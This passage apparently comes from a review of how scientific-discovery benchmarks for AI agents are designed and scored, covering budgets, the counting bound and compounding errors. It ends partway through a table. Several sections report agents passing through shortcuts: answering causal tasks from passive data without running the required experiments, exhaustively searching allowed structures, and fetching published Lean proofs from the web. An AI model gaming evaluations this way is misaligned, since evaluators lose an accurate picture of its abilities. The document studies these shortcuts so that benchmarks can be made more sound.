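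Publishing the scoring rule removes one possible cause of failure. In DiscoverPhysics, agents lost marks under rubrics they could not see, whereas here they know exactly what will count. But the text also lists which kinds of system are possible. Scientists studying a new phenomenon seldom have such a complete list, and a strong model can exploit it. Lorup tried six harder levels with extra hidden structure, all of which passed the gate. At each level, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 7 or 8 of the 8 instances it attempted, sometimes by using Python to search every structure the text allowed.

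The gate also uses only 64 instances, so a policy whose true success rate is above the 0.25 limit can meet it by chance. A policy with a true rate of 30% would pass 16 or fewer instances, and so meet the limit, almost a quarter of the time. In a later audit on separate instances, one level's non-deductive policy passed 17 of 64, one more than the limit allows.

Even a shortcut within the limits can matter when scores are low. In a family of tasks about auditing digital certificates, the strongest shortcut passes 25% to 33% of instances, depending on the level. Lorup trained a small model whose success rate in this family rose from 4.9% to 18.8%. That is still below the shortcut's pass rate, so the score alone can't show that the model learned to audit certificates.

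Training can also make an agent use a shortcut more often, even if it seldom works. Some of the causal tasks ask for the joint effect of several variables, which an agent should measure by intervening. The small model answered from passive data alone in 5 of 23 such episodes before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. Passive estimates fall within the tolerance on only 7% to 16% of instances, but the model did little better than that anyway. Lorup recommends checking both that the answer is right and that the agent ran the required experiment, which is possible because the records include every experiment.

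Lorup acknowledges that calibration cannot exclude shortcuts that nobody has written down. It also does not apply its limit to one shortcut that it reports. In the long tasks about controlling an industrial plant, the agent must tune two nested control loops, and tuning the outer loop as if the inner one were perfect works on 44% to 72% of instances. A pass on those levels is therefore weaker evidence of the skill than a pass elsewhere.

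A fixed routine can pass some tasks by analysing results correctly, without choosing which experiments to run. Lorup ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and had the reference solver analyse the readings. On the core levels, this routine solved 98% to 100% of instances in a family about choosing between mechanisms, but only 2% to 28% in a family about inferring a rule from examples. A high score in the mechanism family is therefore evidence of good analysis, but not of an ability to choose experiments.

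### Two gates for laboratory campaigns

Designers can easily test a policy on new instances of generated tasks, but real laboratory data are limited and often contain accidental clues. Wen and Liu had to look for these clues in each of the six campaigns of Autonomous Science Bench, which are all based on published experiments. Five campaigns replay recorded measurements, while the propylene campaign uses a model from the original study to predict them.

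In each campaign, the agent starts with a small set of measured designs, orders more measurements in three or four rounds, and then submits a function that scores designs it has not seen. The budget covers between 1.9% and 10.6% of the candidate pool. An episode passes only if it clears two gates. The *discovery gate* requires enough good designs among those the agent measured. The *learning gate* requires the submitted function to rank a held-out set well, as measured by

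$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{D(v)}{D(v^{*})},\qquad D(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{v_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of the design in place $i$ of the function's ranking. This value is the design's true score minus a fixed baseline, or zero if the score is below the baseline. The logarithm gives more weight to the top places, and $v^{*}$ lists the values from highest to lowest, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The agent can never order the held-out designs.

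| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Measurements and pool | Discovery gate | Learning gate | Trials passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | Enzyme variants more active than the natural one | 384 of 20,000 | 190 hits from 175 families | 0.42 | 8 |
| Biosensor | Proteins that respond to lead but not zinc | 30 of 677 | 21 hits | 0.70 | 7 |
| Propylene | Copper alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 60 of 736 | 7 hits | 0.52 | 6 |
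| Suzuki | Good conditions for each of twelve pairs of reactants | 192 of 2,764 | 32 hits | 0.37 | 12 |
| Oxygen evolution | Metal-oxide catalysts | 192 of 3,419 | 55 hits, counting at most 28 per library | 0.55 | 13 |
| Coercivity | Alloys that are hard to demagnetize | 64 of 604 | 60% of a perfect score over two separate peaks | 0.65 | 5 |

Wen and Liu found strategies that pass one gate and fail the other. On the biosensor campaign, a strategy that orders the variants combining the most changes and ignores every result scores 1.10 times the discovery threshold but only 0.70 times the learning threshold. On the Suzuki campaign, fitting the reference solver's basic model to the 192 best conditions produces a failing ranking (0.86 times the threshold), even though those conditions were selected using the answers. A likely reason is that the best conditions alone provide little evidence about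 what makes others worse. On the coercivity campaign, spreading the measurements evenly over the iron-poor alloys produces a good ranking but too few discoveries.

In the propylene campaign, the original study's optimization method passes the learning gate but finds only about 5 of the required 7 hits. It clears both gates on just 2 of 30 ways of dividing the data, so failing this campaign does not show that an agent is worse than published practice. Most of the tested agents did find seven hits, and 19 of the 24 failed trials missed only the learning gate.

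Some shortcuts came from how the original scientists collected their data. In the biosensor study, the later rounds contained variants that a model had already selected. Ranking the variants in those rounds by their number of changes scores 0.729 (at $k=50$) without any measurement, so Wen and Liu drew the held-out set from the first round. In the nuclease data, they withheld the names of the groups in which the scientists had designed the variants, because the share of hits per group ranges from 0.5% to 76%.

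Variants similar to a good enzyme variant tend to be good too, so an agent could collect hits by ordering many versions of one success. The nuclease campaign therefore also counts how many families of similar variants the hits come from. One trial by Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed only because of this rule. The agent found 195 hits, and its ranking of the held-out variants scored well above the threshold, but the hits came from only 142 families.

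Wen and Liu also checked whether it was possible to pass without taking any measurements. An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must every predictor that ranks the held-out designs using only general rules or the starting data. The best of these predictors reached 4% of the learning threshold on the biosensor campaign, but 82% on the nuclease campaign. A score just below the nuclease threshold is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned much from its experiments.

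The thresholds lie between the reference solver's results and those of simpler strategies, and on some campaigns that gap is small. Wen and Liu required the reference solver to clear both gates by 10% on the released version, and on at least half of the alternative versions. When only the order of the design catalogue changed, the solver passed with all 12 orderings on coercivity but only 6 of 12 on oxygen evolution. It picks its first designs by their distance from one another and breaks ties by catalogue order, so an arbitrary choice at the start can decide whether it passes.

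This makes a single narrow failure on the oxygen evolution campaign hard to interpret, but the campaign's overall results can still be interpreted. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed it in all three trials, and agents passed it more often than they passed any other campaign.

Overall, ten combinations of model and scaffold passed 51 of 180 trials. The best, GPT-6 Astra in the coding tool Codex, passed 72% of its 18 trials, followed by Opus 5.5 in Claude Code with 67%. Coercivity was the hardest campaign, with 5 passes in 30 trials. In 9 of those trials, the agent never reached the second peak. Every agent completed all its rounds and submitted a function in the right format, so none of the failures came from unfinished or unreadable work.

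Of the 129 failed trials, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate, and 66 missed both. Agents differ in which gate they miss more often. Sonnet 5.5 cleared the learning gate in 11 trials and the discovery gate in 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna cleared the learning gate in 6 and the discovery gate in 11. These profiles are rough because each campaign had only three trials.

### Recall and lookup

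The predictors that Wen and Liu ran without measurements are simple rules and small fitted models, so they can't show what a large language model remembers from the original papers. Agents could also search the public web during a trial, though known sources of the answers were blocked. Wen and Liu acknowledge that a model may have memorized the data, or that an agent may get past the block, and say only unpublished results can fully solve the problem.

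Designers can at least measure recall directly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes an audit in which 14 models try to produce the best published formula for each of 118 tasks without seeing any data. Agents have to beat that same formula in the main test. Recalling a weaker formula may reflect background knowledge, but it would not explain a score above the best one.

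Another approach is to change the facts behind a task so that a remembered answer is wrong. DiscoverPhysics does this with invented laws of motion. Wan and Zhu changed the hidden state of their laboratory twins while keeping the task description word for word. A model relying on memory would repeat the original study's conclusion. In 8 of the 10 altered states that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new state. In another, only the direction was right, and in the last, the conclusion was consistent with the new state but the agent had not verified it. Together with the earlier finding that Opus 5.5 passed nothing without experiments, this is good evidence that the scores depend on what agents measure.

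Lorup prevents recall by generating new instances. The program computes each instance from its family, level, number and a key. The key for the final test stays private, so people can train models on the same families without seeing the test instances. Lorup also excludes famous cases, such as the puzzle of finding one counterfeit among twelve coins. In the causal tasks, "humidity" may cause "growth" in one instance and have no effect on it in another, so an agent gains nothing by relying on what the variable names usually mean.

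These measures are less complete where the supply of hidden truths is limited. Lorup compared 3,000 training instances with the development instances at each level and found no repeated truth in 22 families. But four families draw their truths from a fixed bank, and one of them uses published models of chemical reactions that appear in both training and test. An AI model could learn these reaction models in training and recognize them in the test.

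Designers can't regenerate instances of a mathematical problem, because a theorem stays the same. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead controlled what agents could look up. They tested seven agents on 40 research problems that had been open until 2026 and now have solutions. An agent passes only by submitting a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so guessing "true" or "false" earns nothing, even though it would be right about half the time. Yao and colleagues also confirmed that Lean's standard automatic methods could neither prove nor refute any statement in the full benchmark.

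Each agent worked under three conditions: with no outside sources, with a search tool limited to material from before the solutions appeared, and with the live web. In each condition, Yao and colleagues ran every agent both with the freedom to stop when it chose and with repeated prompts to continue, for a total of 14 runs. The best run solved 7 of the 40 problems without outside sources and 27 with the live web. Of the 181 successes on the live web, 167 came after the agent fetched a source of the solution, often with a public Lean proof it could adapt.

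Erdős Problem 152 is an example. The problem is to determine, for sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, how many of those sums have no neighbor among the others. A Google DeepMind system had solved it, and a Lean proof had been public since April 2026. All 28 attempts without the live web failed, including the 14 that could search older material. With the live web, 11 of 14 succeeded, each after the agent fetched the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

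Access to older literature made little difference across the 40 problems, raising the number of solutions in two runs and lowering it in four. The large gain on the live web therefore came mainly from the published solutions.

Cutting off the web does not remove what a model learned in training. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude problems solved before the model's training data ended and problems solved by an AI system from the same developer, since that system's solutions may have reached the model in some form. Their best agent without web access, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 7 of all 40 problems and 4 of the 15 that remained. The rule is cautious, but it may remove the problems best suited to the model's real abilities, because a related system was able to solve them.

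Whether looking up a proof counts as a shortcut depends on the skill being measured. Mathematicians search the literature too, and a benchmark of research assistants might reasonably reward it. Public Lean proofs existed for 34 of the 40 problems, but the best run still left 13 unsolved. In at least 7 of those 13, the agent failed to find or adapt an existing proof.

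## How do budgets shape the score?

An agent can fail a solvable task because it exhausts its budget. The evaluators' limit on tokens, turns or time may stop it a few steps short of the right answer. Running out of experiments usually reflects a weakness in the agent, since choosing what to measure is part of the problem.

Scoring an agent under a budget is fair only if the budget was large enough for someone to succeed. For experiments with few possible outcomes, a short counting argument shows when a budget is too small.

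### The counting bound

Suppose that one of $H$ equally likely hypotheses is true, and an agent may run $n$ experiments with $m$ possible outcomes each. Without noise, the true hypothesis determines the first outcome, that outcome determines which experiment the agent runs next, and so on. Each hypothesis therefore produces a single sequence of outcomes, and there are at most $m^n$ sequences. If two hypotheses produce the same sequence, the agent gives the same answer for both and is wrong for at least one. So $n$ experiments can separate at most $m^n$ hypotheses.

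The argument also limits how often an agent can succeed when the budget is too small. Let $\hat h(y)$ be the agent's answer after it sees the sequence $y$, and let $P_h(y)$ be the probability of that sequence if $h$ is true. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{y}P_{\hat h(y)}(y)\le\frac{m^n}{H},$$

because the sum has at most $m^n$ terms and none of them exceeds 1. This version also holds for noisy experiments. Choosing at random does not help, since a random strategy is an average of fixed ones.

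Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved the result for group testing, where a laboratory tests several samples together to find contaminated ones. Each test has two outcomes, so once the budget is below the minimum, removing another test halves the best possible success rate. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) calls this result the *counting bound*, and *Small error algorithms for tropical group testing* (2023) extends the proof to tests with more than two outcomes.

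The counterfeit-coin puzzle shows what the bound can and cannot settle. One of twelve coins is heavier or lighter than the rest, and the solver must use a balance to find it and determine which. That makes 24 hypotheses. A weighing has three outcomes (left pan heavier, right pan heavier, or balance), so two weighings give 9 sequences, and no strategy can be right in more than 9 of the 24 cases. Three weighings give 27 sequences, which is enough in principle. *On Anomaly Identification and the Counterfeit Coin Problem* (2009) gives a fixed plan that works:

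| Weighing | Left pan | Right pan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 7, 11 | 4, 6, 9, 12 |

If coin 7 is heavy, the right pan is heavier in the first weighing, the pans balance in the second, and the left pan is heavier in the third. If coin 7 is light, left and right swap. Each of the 24 hypotheses produces a different sequence. The three sequences that never occur are the pans balancing every time, the left pan being heavier every time, and the right pan being heavier every time.

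Thirteen coins give 26 hypotheses, fewer than the 27 possible outcomes of three weighings, but three weighings are still not enough. Suppose the first weighing puts $k$ coins on each pan. If the pans balance, $13-2k$ coins remain, with $2(13-2k)$ hypotheses. The last two weighings can separate at most 9, so $k$ must be at least 5. If the left pan is heavier, either one of its $k$ coins is heavy or one of the $k$ coins on the right is light, which leaves $2k$ hypotheses, so $k$ can be at most 4. No first weighing meets both conditions. The best strategy gets 25 of the 26 cases right. It always finds the odd coin, but if that coin was never on the balance, the solver has to guess whether it is heavy or light.

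As *Solution to the Counterfeit Coin Problem and its Generalization* (2010) explains, the obstacle is that both pans must hold the same number of coins. One extra coin known to be genuine removes this obstacle. The solver can then weigh five of the thirteen coins against four others plus the genuine one, and the three outcomes leave 9, 9 and 8 hypotheses, which two more weighings can separate. *Optimal non-adaptive solutions for the counterfeit coin problem* (2015) treats access to genuine coins as one of the conditions that define different versions of the puzzle. If the solver knows in advance that the odd coin is light, the bound is exact, and three weighings handle 27 coins, as *Alternator Coins* (2016) shows by splitting the coins into three equal piles each time.

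A task therefore cannot be solved reliably if its budget is below the counting bound. A budget that meets the bound may still be too small, and the only way to prove that it is enough is to find a strategy that works within it.

Some benchmarks set the budget exactly at the bound. On the easiest group-testing level of Openhagen Worlds, the suite of generated tasks described earlier, an agent has five tests to find one contaminated sample among 32. Since $2^5=32$, every test has to halve the remaining candidates, and an agent that wastes one can be right at most half the time. Agents can still score well with a budget this tight. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved all eight instances it played at this level and all 24 it played on the three standard coin levels. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, solved 6 of the 24 coin instances, though Lorup had also limited its thinking to 4,096 tokens per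 decision.

### Paying for evidence

When an experiment returns a number on a continuous scale, the bound is of little use because there is no fixed number of possible outcomes. Noise then limits the agent, so designers need statistics to decide how much data is enough.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, built a sandbox that imitates online product testing. An outcome depends on some of the visible variables, which have random strings for names so that an agent can't guess their roles. The agent must find the direct causes of the outcome and estimate how strongly each one affects it. Four actions are available:

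- *Observe* returns the values of all variables for a sample of the population, at a price per member.
- *Experiment* costs more per member. The agent picks one or more variables and two settings for them, and the sandbox applies each setting to a random half of the sample.
- *Check budget* returns the money left.
- *Submit* ends the episode.

To avoid mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one, like humidity in the earlier example, the agent has to change one candidate while holding the others fixed. Liu and colleagues price a task by what a competent statistician would need:

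$$B_{\text{test}}=10(p+1)\,c_o+\min(2k,\,p)\,\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta_{\min}^2}\,c_e.$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidates, $k$ is the number of true causes, $c_o$ and $c_e$ are the prices of observing and experimenting, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest effect a cause can have. The first term covers a rough screening of all candidates by observation. The second covers one controlled experiment on each candidate that passes the screening, with a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect about 80% of the time. The default budget is five times the total.

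Whether $B_{\text{test}}$ is enough depends on the strategy. A script that tests every candidate by controlled experiment found the exact set of causes in 79 of 300 trials at that budget and in 296 of 300 at the default. Another script, which used only observations and separated the variables by statistical adjustment, succeeded in 296 of 300 trials at the smaller budget. This works because the sandbox has no hidden variables. Someone who had tried only the first script might have concluded that the smaller budget made most tasks impossible.

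Liu and colleagues varied the agents' budget. In the linear setting, where an effect has the same strength at every level of its cause, a 125-fold increase raised the share of episodes in which the agent identified exactly the right causes from 17% to 78%. The agents used the larger budget mainly to test more candidate causes. At the lowest budget, 90% of the errors that the evaluators could trace concerned candidates the agent had never tested, and at the highest budget none did. But the agents ran no controlled experiments below the highest budget, and at that budget only 15% of episodes included one.

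In the nonlinear setting, where the agent must also work out the shape of each effect, Liu and colleagues ran a scripted solver on the same instances at each budget. The curve error in the table is the median distance between the estimated and true effects, relative to the size of the settings tested.

| Budget | Solver finds exact causes | Agents find exact causes | Solver's curve error | Agents' curve error |
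|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 82.0% | 9.7% | 0.045 | 0.187 |
| 5× | 94.0% | 37.5% | 0.032 | 0.098 |
| 25× | 96.7% | 67.3% | 0.030 | 0.074 |
| 125× | 96.7% | 72.9% | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Even with 125 times the solver's lowest budget, the agents did worse on both measures than the solver did at that budget. Their low score at the lowest budget therefore reflects poor use of the money more than a lack of it. Unlike in the linear setting, the agents ran more controlled experiments as the budget grew, and the median rose from 4 to 14 per episode.

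A tighter limit can also raise the score. In the linear setting, Liu and colleagues capped how much data an agent could buy in a single action, and the share of episodes in which the agent identified exactly the right causes rose from 21% to 64%. The best cap was close to the sample size that one well-designed experiment needs. The cap in effect set the sample size for the agent, so part of the improvement came from removing a decision that the benchmark was meant to test.

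### A graded score at 210 measurements

An agent passes a Causal Discovery Bench task only if it finds the exact causes. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) studies tasks with no pass mark. A model proposes molecules, and a program called an oracle scores each one for some property, such as similarity to a known drug. The original benchmark had 23 such tasks and allowed 10,000 oracle calls per task. Hu and colleagues allowed 210, which covered ten random starting molecules and 20 batches of ten proposals. The result for each task is the mean score of the ten best molecules found.

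Claude Opus 5, working in one continuous conversation without special software, averaged 0.596 over the 23 tasks. GenMol, a model trained on drug-like molecules, averaged 0.590, and ExLLM, an elaborate scaffold around a language model, averaged 0.738. For four of the tasks, Hu and colleagues also counted the calls other methods needed to match Opus 5. ExLLM needed at most 210 on each. Many of the older methods needed 20 to 40 times as many, and some never matched Opus 5.

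The ranking of methods depends on the budget. A method that learns slowly may score poorly after 210 calls and well after 10,000. Both results are valid, but the one at 210 calls is more useful to a chemist who must synthesize every candidate. A graded score also shows how far the weaker methods fell short, which a pass rate would not.

An agent's score depends on how often it can react to its measurements, as well as how many it gets. In another part of the study, models searched for the highest point of a mathematical function with 120 evaluations. On one disguised function of three variables, Opus 5 ended on average 0.000001 below the maximum when it chose one point at a time, and 0.011 below when it had to choose points in batches of four. Batching kept the number of evaluations the same but reduced the model's opportunities to change course from 120 to 30. A standard statistical optimizer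 did about equally well either way, so the larger gap reflects how the model uses feedback and not only the harder conditions.

### When tokens, steps or time run out

Compute limits can change a score as much as experiment budgets do. Lorup ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice on the same 84 instances from the harder levels of Openhagen Worlds. The model solved 32 at its default reasoning effort, with at most 16,384 tokens per call, and 57 at maximum effort, with up to 393,216 tokens per call. The reference solver, which had passed the suite's admission test, solved 79.

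Effort and token limit changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But the token limit did not cause the remaining failures, because the longest call in the second run used 170,299 tokens, less than half the limit, and every episode ended with an answer. Flash failed 27 instances in that run, and the reference solver failed at most five of them.

The limit also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran without a token limit of this kind, solved 71 of the same 84 instances. That is more than twice as many as Flash solved in its first run, but only 14 more than Flash solved in its second.

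Other benchmarks limit the number of steps. In *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers a chain of questions about computer-science papers. It has to find the papers, read their figures and tables, and combine what it found to answer a final question. An episode passes only if every answer is right. The agent normally has 10 steps per question. If it has not finished by then, it gets one last chance to answer.

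Dong and colleagues also tested limits of 5 and 15 steps, in addition to the default of 10. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the success rate and sharply reduced failures from running out of steps, but raising it to 15 hardly changed either. The default limit therefore does not explain why GPT-5.2, the best of the eight models tested, passed only 39.6% of episodes. Two human experts with the same tools passed 85.1%.

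A limit can also affect two versions of the same agent differently. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested whether a language model does better science when its prompt describes a scientific profession in detail. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted 60 biological puzzles from BioMysteryBench three times with each of two prompts. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," and the other was a manual of several pages on how a bioinformatician works. Kassis stopped any run that reached 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes without an answer and scored it zero.

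| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean solve rate | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Runs stopped at the token limit | 44 of 180 | 63 of 180 |
| Runs stopped at the time limit | 17 of 180 | 25 of 180 |
| Solve rate among finished runs (first attempt only) | 87.8% | 87.9% |

The model scored lower on biology with the long prompt, and much of the difference comes from how Kassis counted tokens. The scaffold sends the whole prompt again on every turn, and each copy counts toward the token limit, so the agent with the longer prompt had fewer tokens left for the work. The agent was instructed to do no more than about 20 minutes of work but was not told about the token limit, so it could not plan for that limit.

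Kassis works for the company that publishes these professional prompts, so the result goes against the company's interests. But it covers only one model in one scaffold. The cloud machines may also have kept software from earlier runs, which could have affected later ones. The solve rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because Kassis selected the problems and wrote new grading rules.

### Why finished runs can't be scored alone

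The runs that finish are not a fair sample, because hard problems take longer and are more likely to hit the limit. The two prompts score equally in the last row of the table, which ignores the runs that the limit cut off, but this doesn't establish that they are equally good.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, and that with unlimited time an agent would solve 45 of the short tasks and 10 of the long ones, for a solve rate of 55%. If a time limit cuts off every long task, the score is 45% when unfinished runs count as failures and 90% when they are left out. The 90% figure is much further from 55%, and leaving out unfinished runs would also reward an agent for getting stuck on difficult tasks.

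Kassis warns that the finished runs do not prove equal reasoning under the two prompts, because the prompt affects which runs finish. The data still give rough bounds on the solve rates without limits, assuming that the finished runs would have gone the same way. If every run that Kassis stopped would have failed, the rates would be the reported 56.7% for the short prompt and 46.7% for the long one. If every stopped run would have succeeded, they would be about 91% and 96%. The short prompt's range lies within the long prompt's, so the experiment can't show which prompt would do better with enough tokens and time. It does show that the short prompt did better under these limits, which is what matters to someone who has to pay for the tokens.

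It is sometimes hard to tell which runs a limit affected. On the standard levels of Openhagen Worlds, a call that reaches the token limit returns nothing, and two such calls in a row end the episode. There, 37% of Flash's episodes ended without a valid action, almost always for this reason. Flash solved 58% of all episodes and 93% of those it completed. On the harder levels, Lorup instead sent a follow-up request that included the interrupted reasoning and asked for an action without further thought. Almost every episode then ended with a proper answer, though often a wrong one. Excluding unfinished runs would therefore barely change the score on these levels, even though 27% of Flash's decisions had hit the limit.

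Episodes whose last decision came from such a follow-up request succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Lorup cautions that this difference does not measure the effect of the limit, because hard instances also make the model think longer. The rerun with a higher limit is better evidence because it compares the same instances under both limits.

Liu and colleagues use another rule for unfinished episodes. An agent that runs out of money or turns gets one more turn in which it can only submit. If it submits nothing, they grade it as if it had named no causes. Any of these rules can be reasonable, but a solve rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the rule and the share of episodes that reached a limit.

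### Reading a curve of score against budget

Running the same agent on the same tasks at several budgets can show whether a budget was too tight, which a single score can't. The results need to be interpreted differently for each of the two kinds of budget.

If the score still rises as the compute budget grows, it understates what agents can do, because the limit is stopping some that could have gone further. If the score is flat and few episodes reach the limit, more compute of that kind is unlikely to help. EpiBench meets both of these conditions between 10 and 15 steps. In Flash's second run, no call reached the limit, but nobody has tested whether more effort would raise its score again.

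A flat curve still doesn't prove that the agent is at fault, because some other restriction may be holding it back. In EpiBench, the agent usually has to answer the final question from memory, with every tool switched off, so extra steps can't help there. When Dong and colleagues switched the tools back on for that question, success rose substantially, an effect that the curve for steps alone doesn't show. They had restricted the tools to test whether agents can reuse evidence they have already gathered.

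When an agent's score rises with its experiment budget, the smaller budget may have been too small for any agent to do well, or the agent may have wasted it. The reference solver's score at the same budget helps distinguish these explanations. In the nonlinear tasks of Causal Discovery Bench, the solver found the exact causes in 82% of instances at the lowest budget, so a shortage of data can't explain most of the agents' failures there. If the solver had also scored 10%, the agents' result would not have been evidence of poor experimental choices. In the twelve-coin puzzle, for example, no agent can be right more than 37.5% of the time with two weighings.

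Scripted solvers are less useful for judging a compute budget, because they already contain the method and so need hardly any computation. The best available check is usually another run with a larger budget. For Flash at maximum effort, such a run cost $0.12 to $0.53 per episode, depending on the level. It would cost far more on BixBench3, where attempts are much longer.

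## Why can an agent that gets most steps right still have a low solve rate?

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, even with a generous budget. If one mistake fails the episode, an agent can do most of the work correctly and still rarely pass.

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that the agent must get all of them right, and that it gets each one right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance of getting the first two right is $p\times p$, and every further step multiplies the result by $p$ again, so the solve rate is

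$$R=p^n.$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of steps therefore solves $0.9^8=43\%$ of eight-step tasks and $0.9^{20}=12\%$ of twenty-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to find how long a task an agent can finish with a given chance $s$:

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets 90% of steps right has at least an even chance of completing 6 steps in a row. At 99%, that rises to 68 steps, and at 99.9%, to 692. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

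### Repairs and shared failures

The formula holds only if agents never repair a mistake. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the solve rate as $[1-(1-p)^r]^n$ when an agent can recognize a failed step and has $r$ attempts at each. With $p=0.9$, a second attempt at each step raises the solve rate on twenty-step tasks from 12% to 82%. But a wrong scientific inference seldom produces an error message, so the agent may not notice that the step failed.

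Agents may also repair a mistake several steps later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models episodes in which an error can be repaired or become permanent. In one example, an episode that is free of errors has a 3% chance of picking one up at each step, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. Without repairs, the episode has a 22% chance of being free of errors after 50 steps. If the agent has a 50% chance of repairing an error at each step, that chance rises to 84%.

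The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the success rates of the steps, $p_1,\dots,p_n$, give only a range, which *Odds Law* (2026) derives:

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\;R\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

If an agent gets each of eight required steps right in 90% of episodes, its solve rate can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 90% if all the failures occur in the same tenth of episodes, and 20% if each failure occurs in a different episode.

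Real agents' solve rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on average when it attempted them separately, which predicts a solve rate of about 35% for chains of twenty segments. It actually solved 72.7% of these chains. One likely reason is that an agent that passes the early segments of a chain tends to pass the later ones too. Another is lenient grading, since the grader checks only the final segment and the earlier results that later work depends on.

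In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, some weaker models did worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies a pass rate of 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it passed only 22.2% of them. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which would lower the pass rate.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the solve rate. Ord's evidence came from 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that the evaluation organization METR assembled.

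If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.32$ times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports an 80% length between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% length, so the constant failure rate was at best an approximation.

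Ord abandoned the hypothesis in February 2026, after a reanalysis fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

to METR's data. Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $s$ sets the time scale. A value of $k=1$ means a constant failure rate, and a lower value suggests a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

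But the same curve can arise when the failure rate never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks and $(0.81+0.09)/2=45\%$ of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) simulated tasks with constant but differing failure rates, and the fitted curve had $k=0.53$. An estimate below 1 therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work.

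Zhao then compared the same steps in short and long tasks. The model Qwen3-8B received a starting number and two lists, and at each step had to multiply the previous result by one listed number and add another. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but only 573 of 800 at the long one.

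Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer, and the lists accounted for about half the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of the short task.

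In these experiments $p$ fell as $n$ grew, so predicting performance on long tasks from accuracy on short ones would have given too high an estimate. The models only did arithmetic, without tools, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents that run experiments.

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up one number per turn and adding it. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without intermediate reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of these earlier answers were wrong. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

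When one mistake leads to others, the later mistakes lower the solve rate under strict scoring only if the agent could have repaired the first one. Otherwise, the episode has already failed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long episodes to 44% in the last third. That average includes episodes that had already failed, which limits what it shows about solve rates. Accuracy may have fallen less in episodes that agents could still solve.

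### Stage by stage through a campaign

Openhagen Worlds, the suite of generated tasks, includes *campaigns* of three, five, and eight or more questions about one hidden system. The agent must commit to an answer at each stage before going on, and passes only if every answer is right. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its default effort. The third column gives the value of $p$ that would produce the solve rate if all stages were independent and equally hard.

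| Stages | Solve rate | Implied accuracy per stage | Measured accuracy at the first stage | Measured accuracy at the third, fifth or eighth stage |
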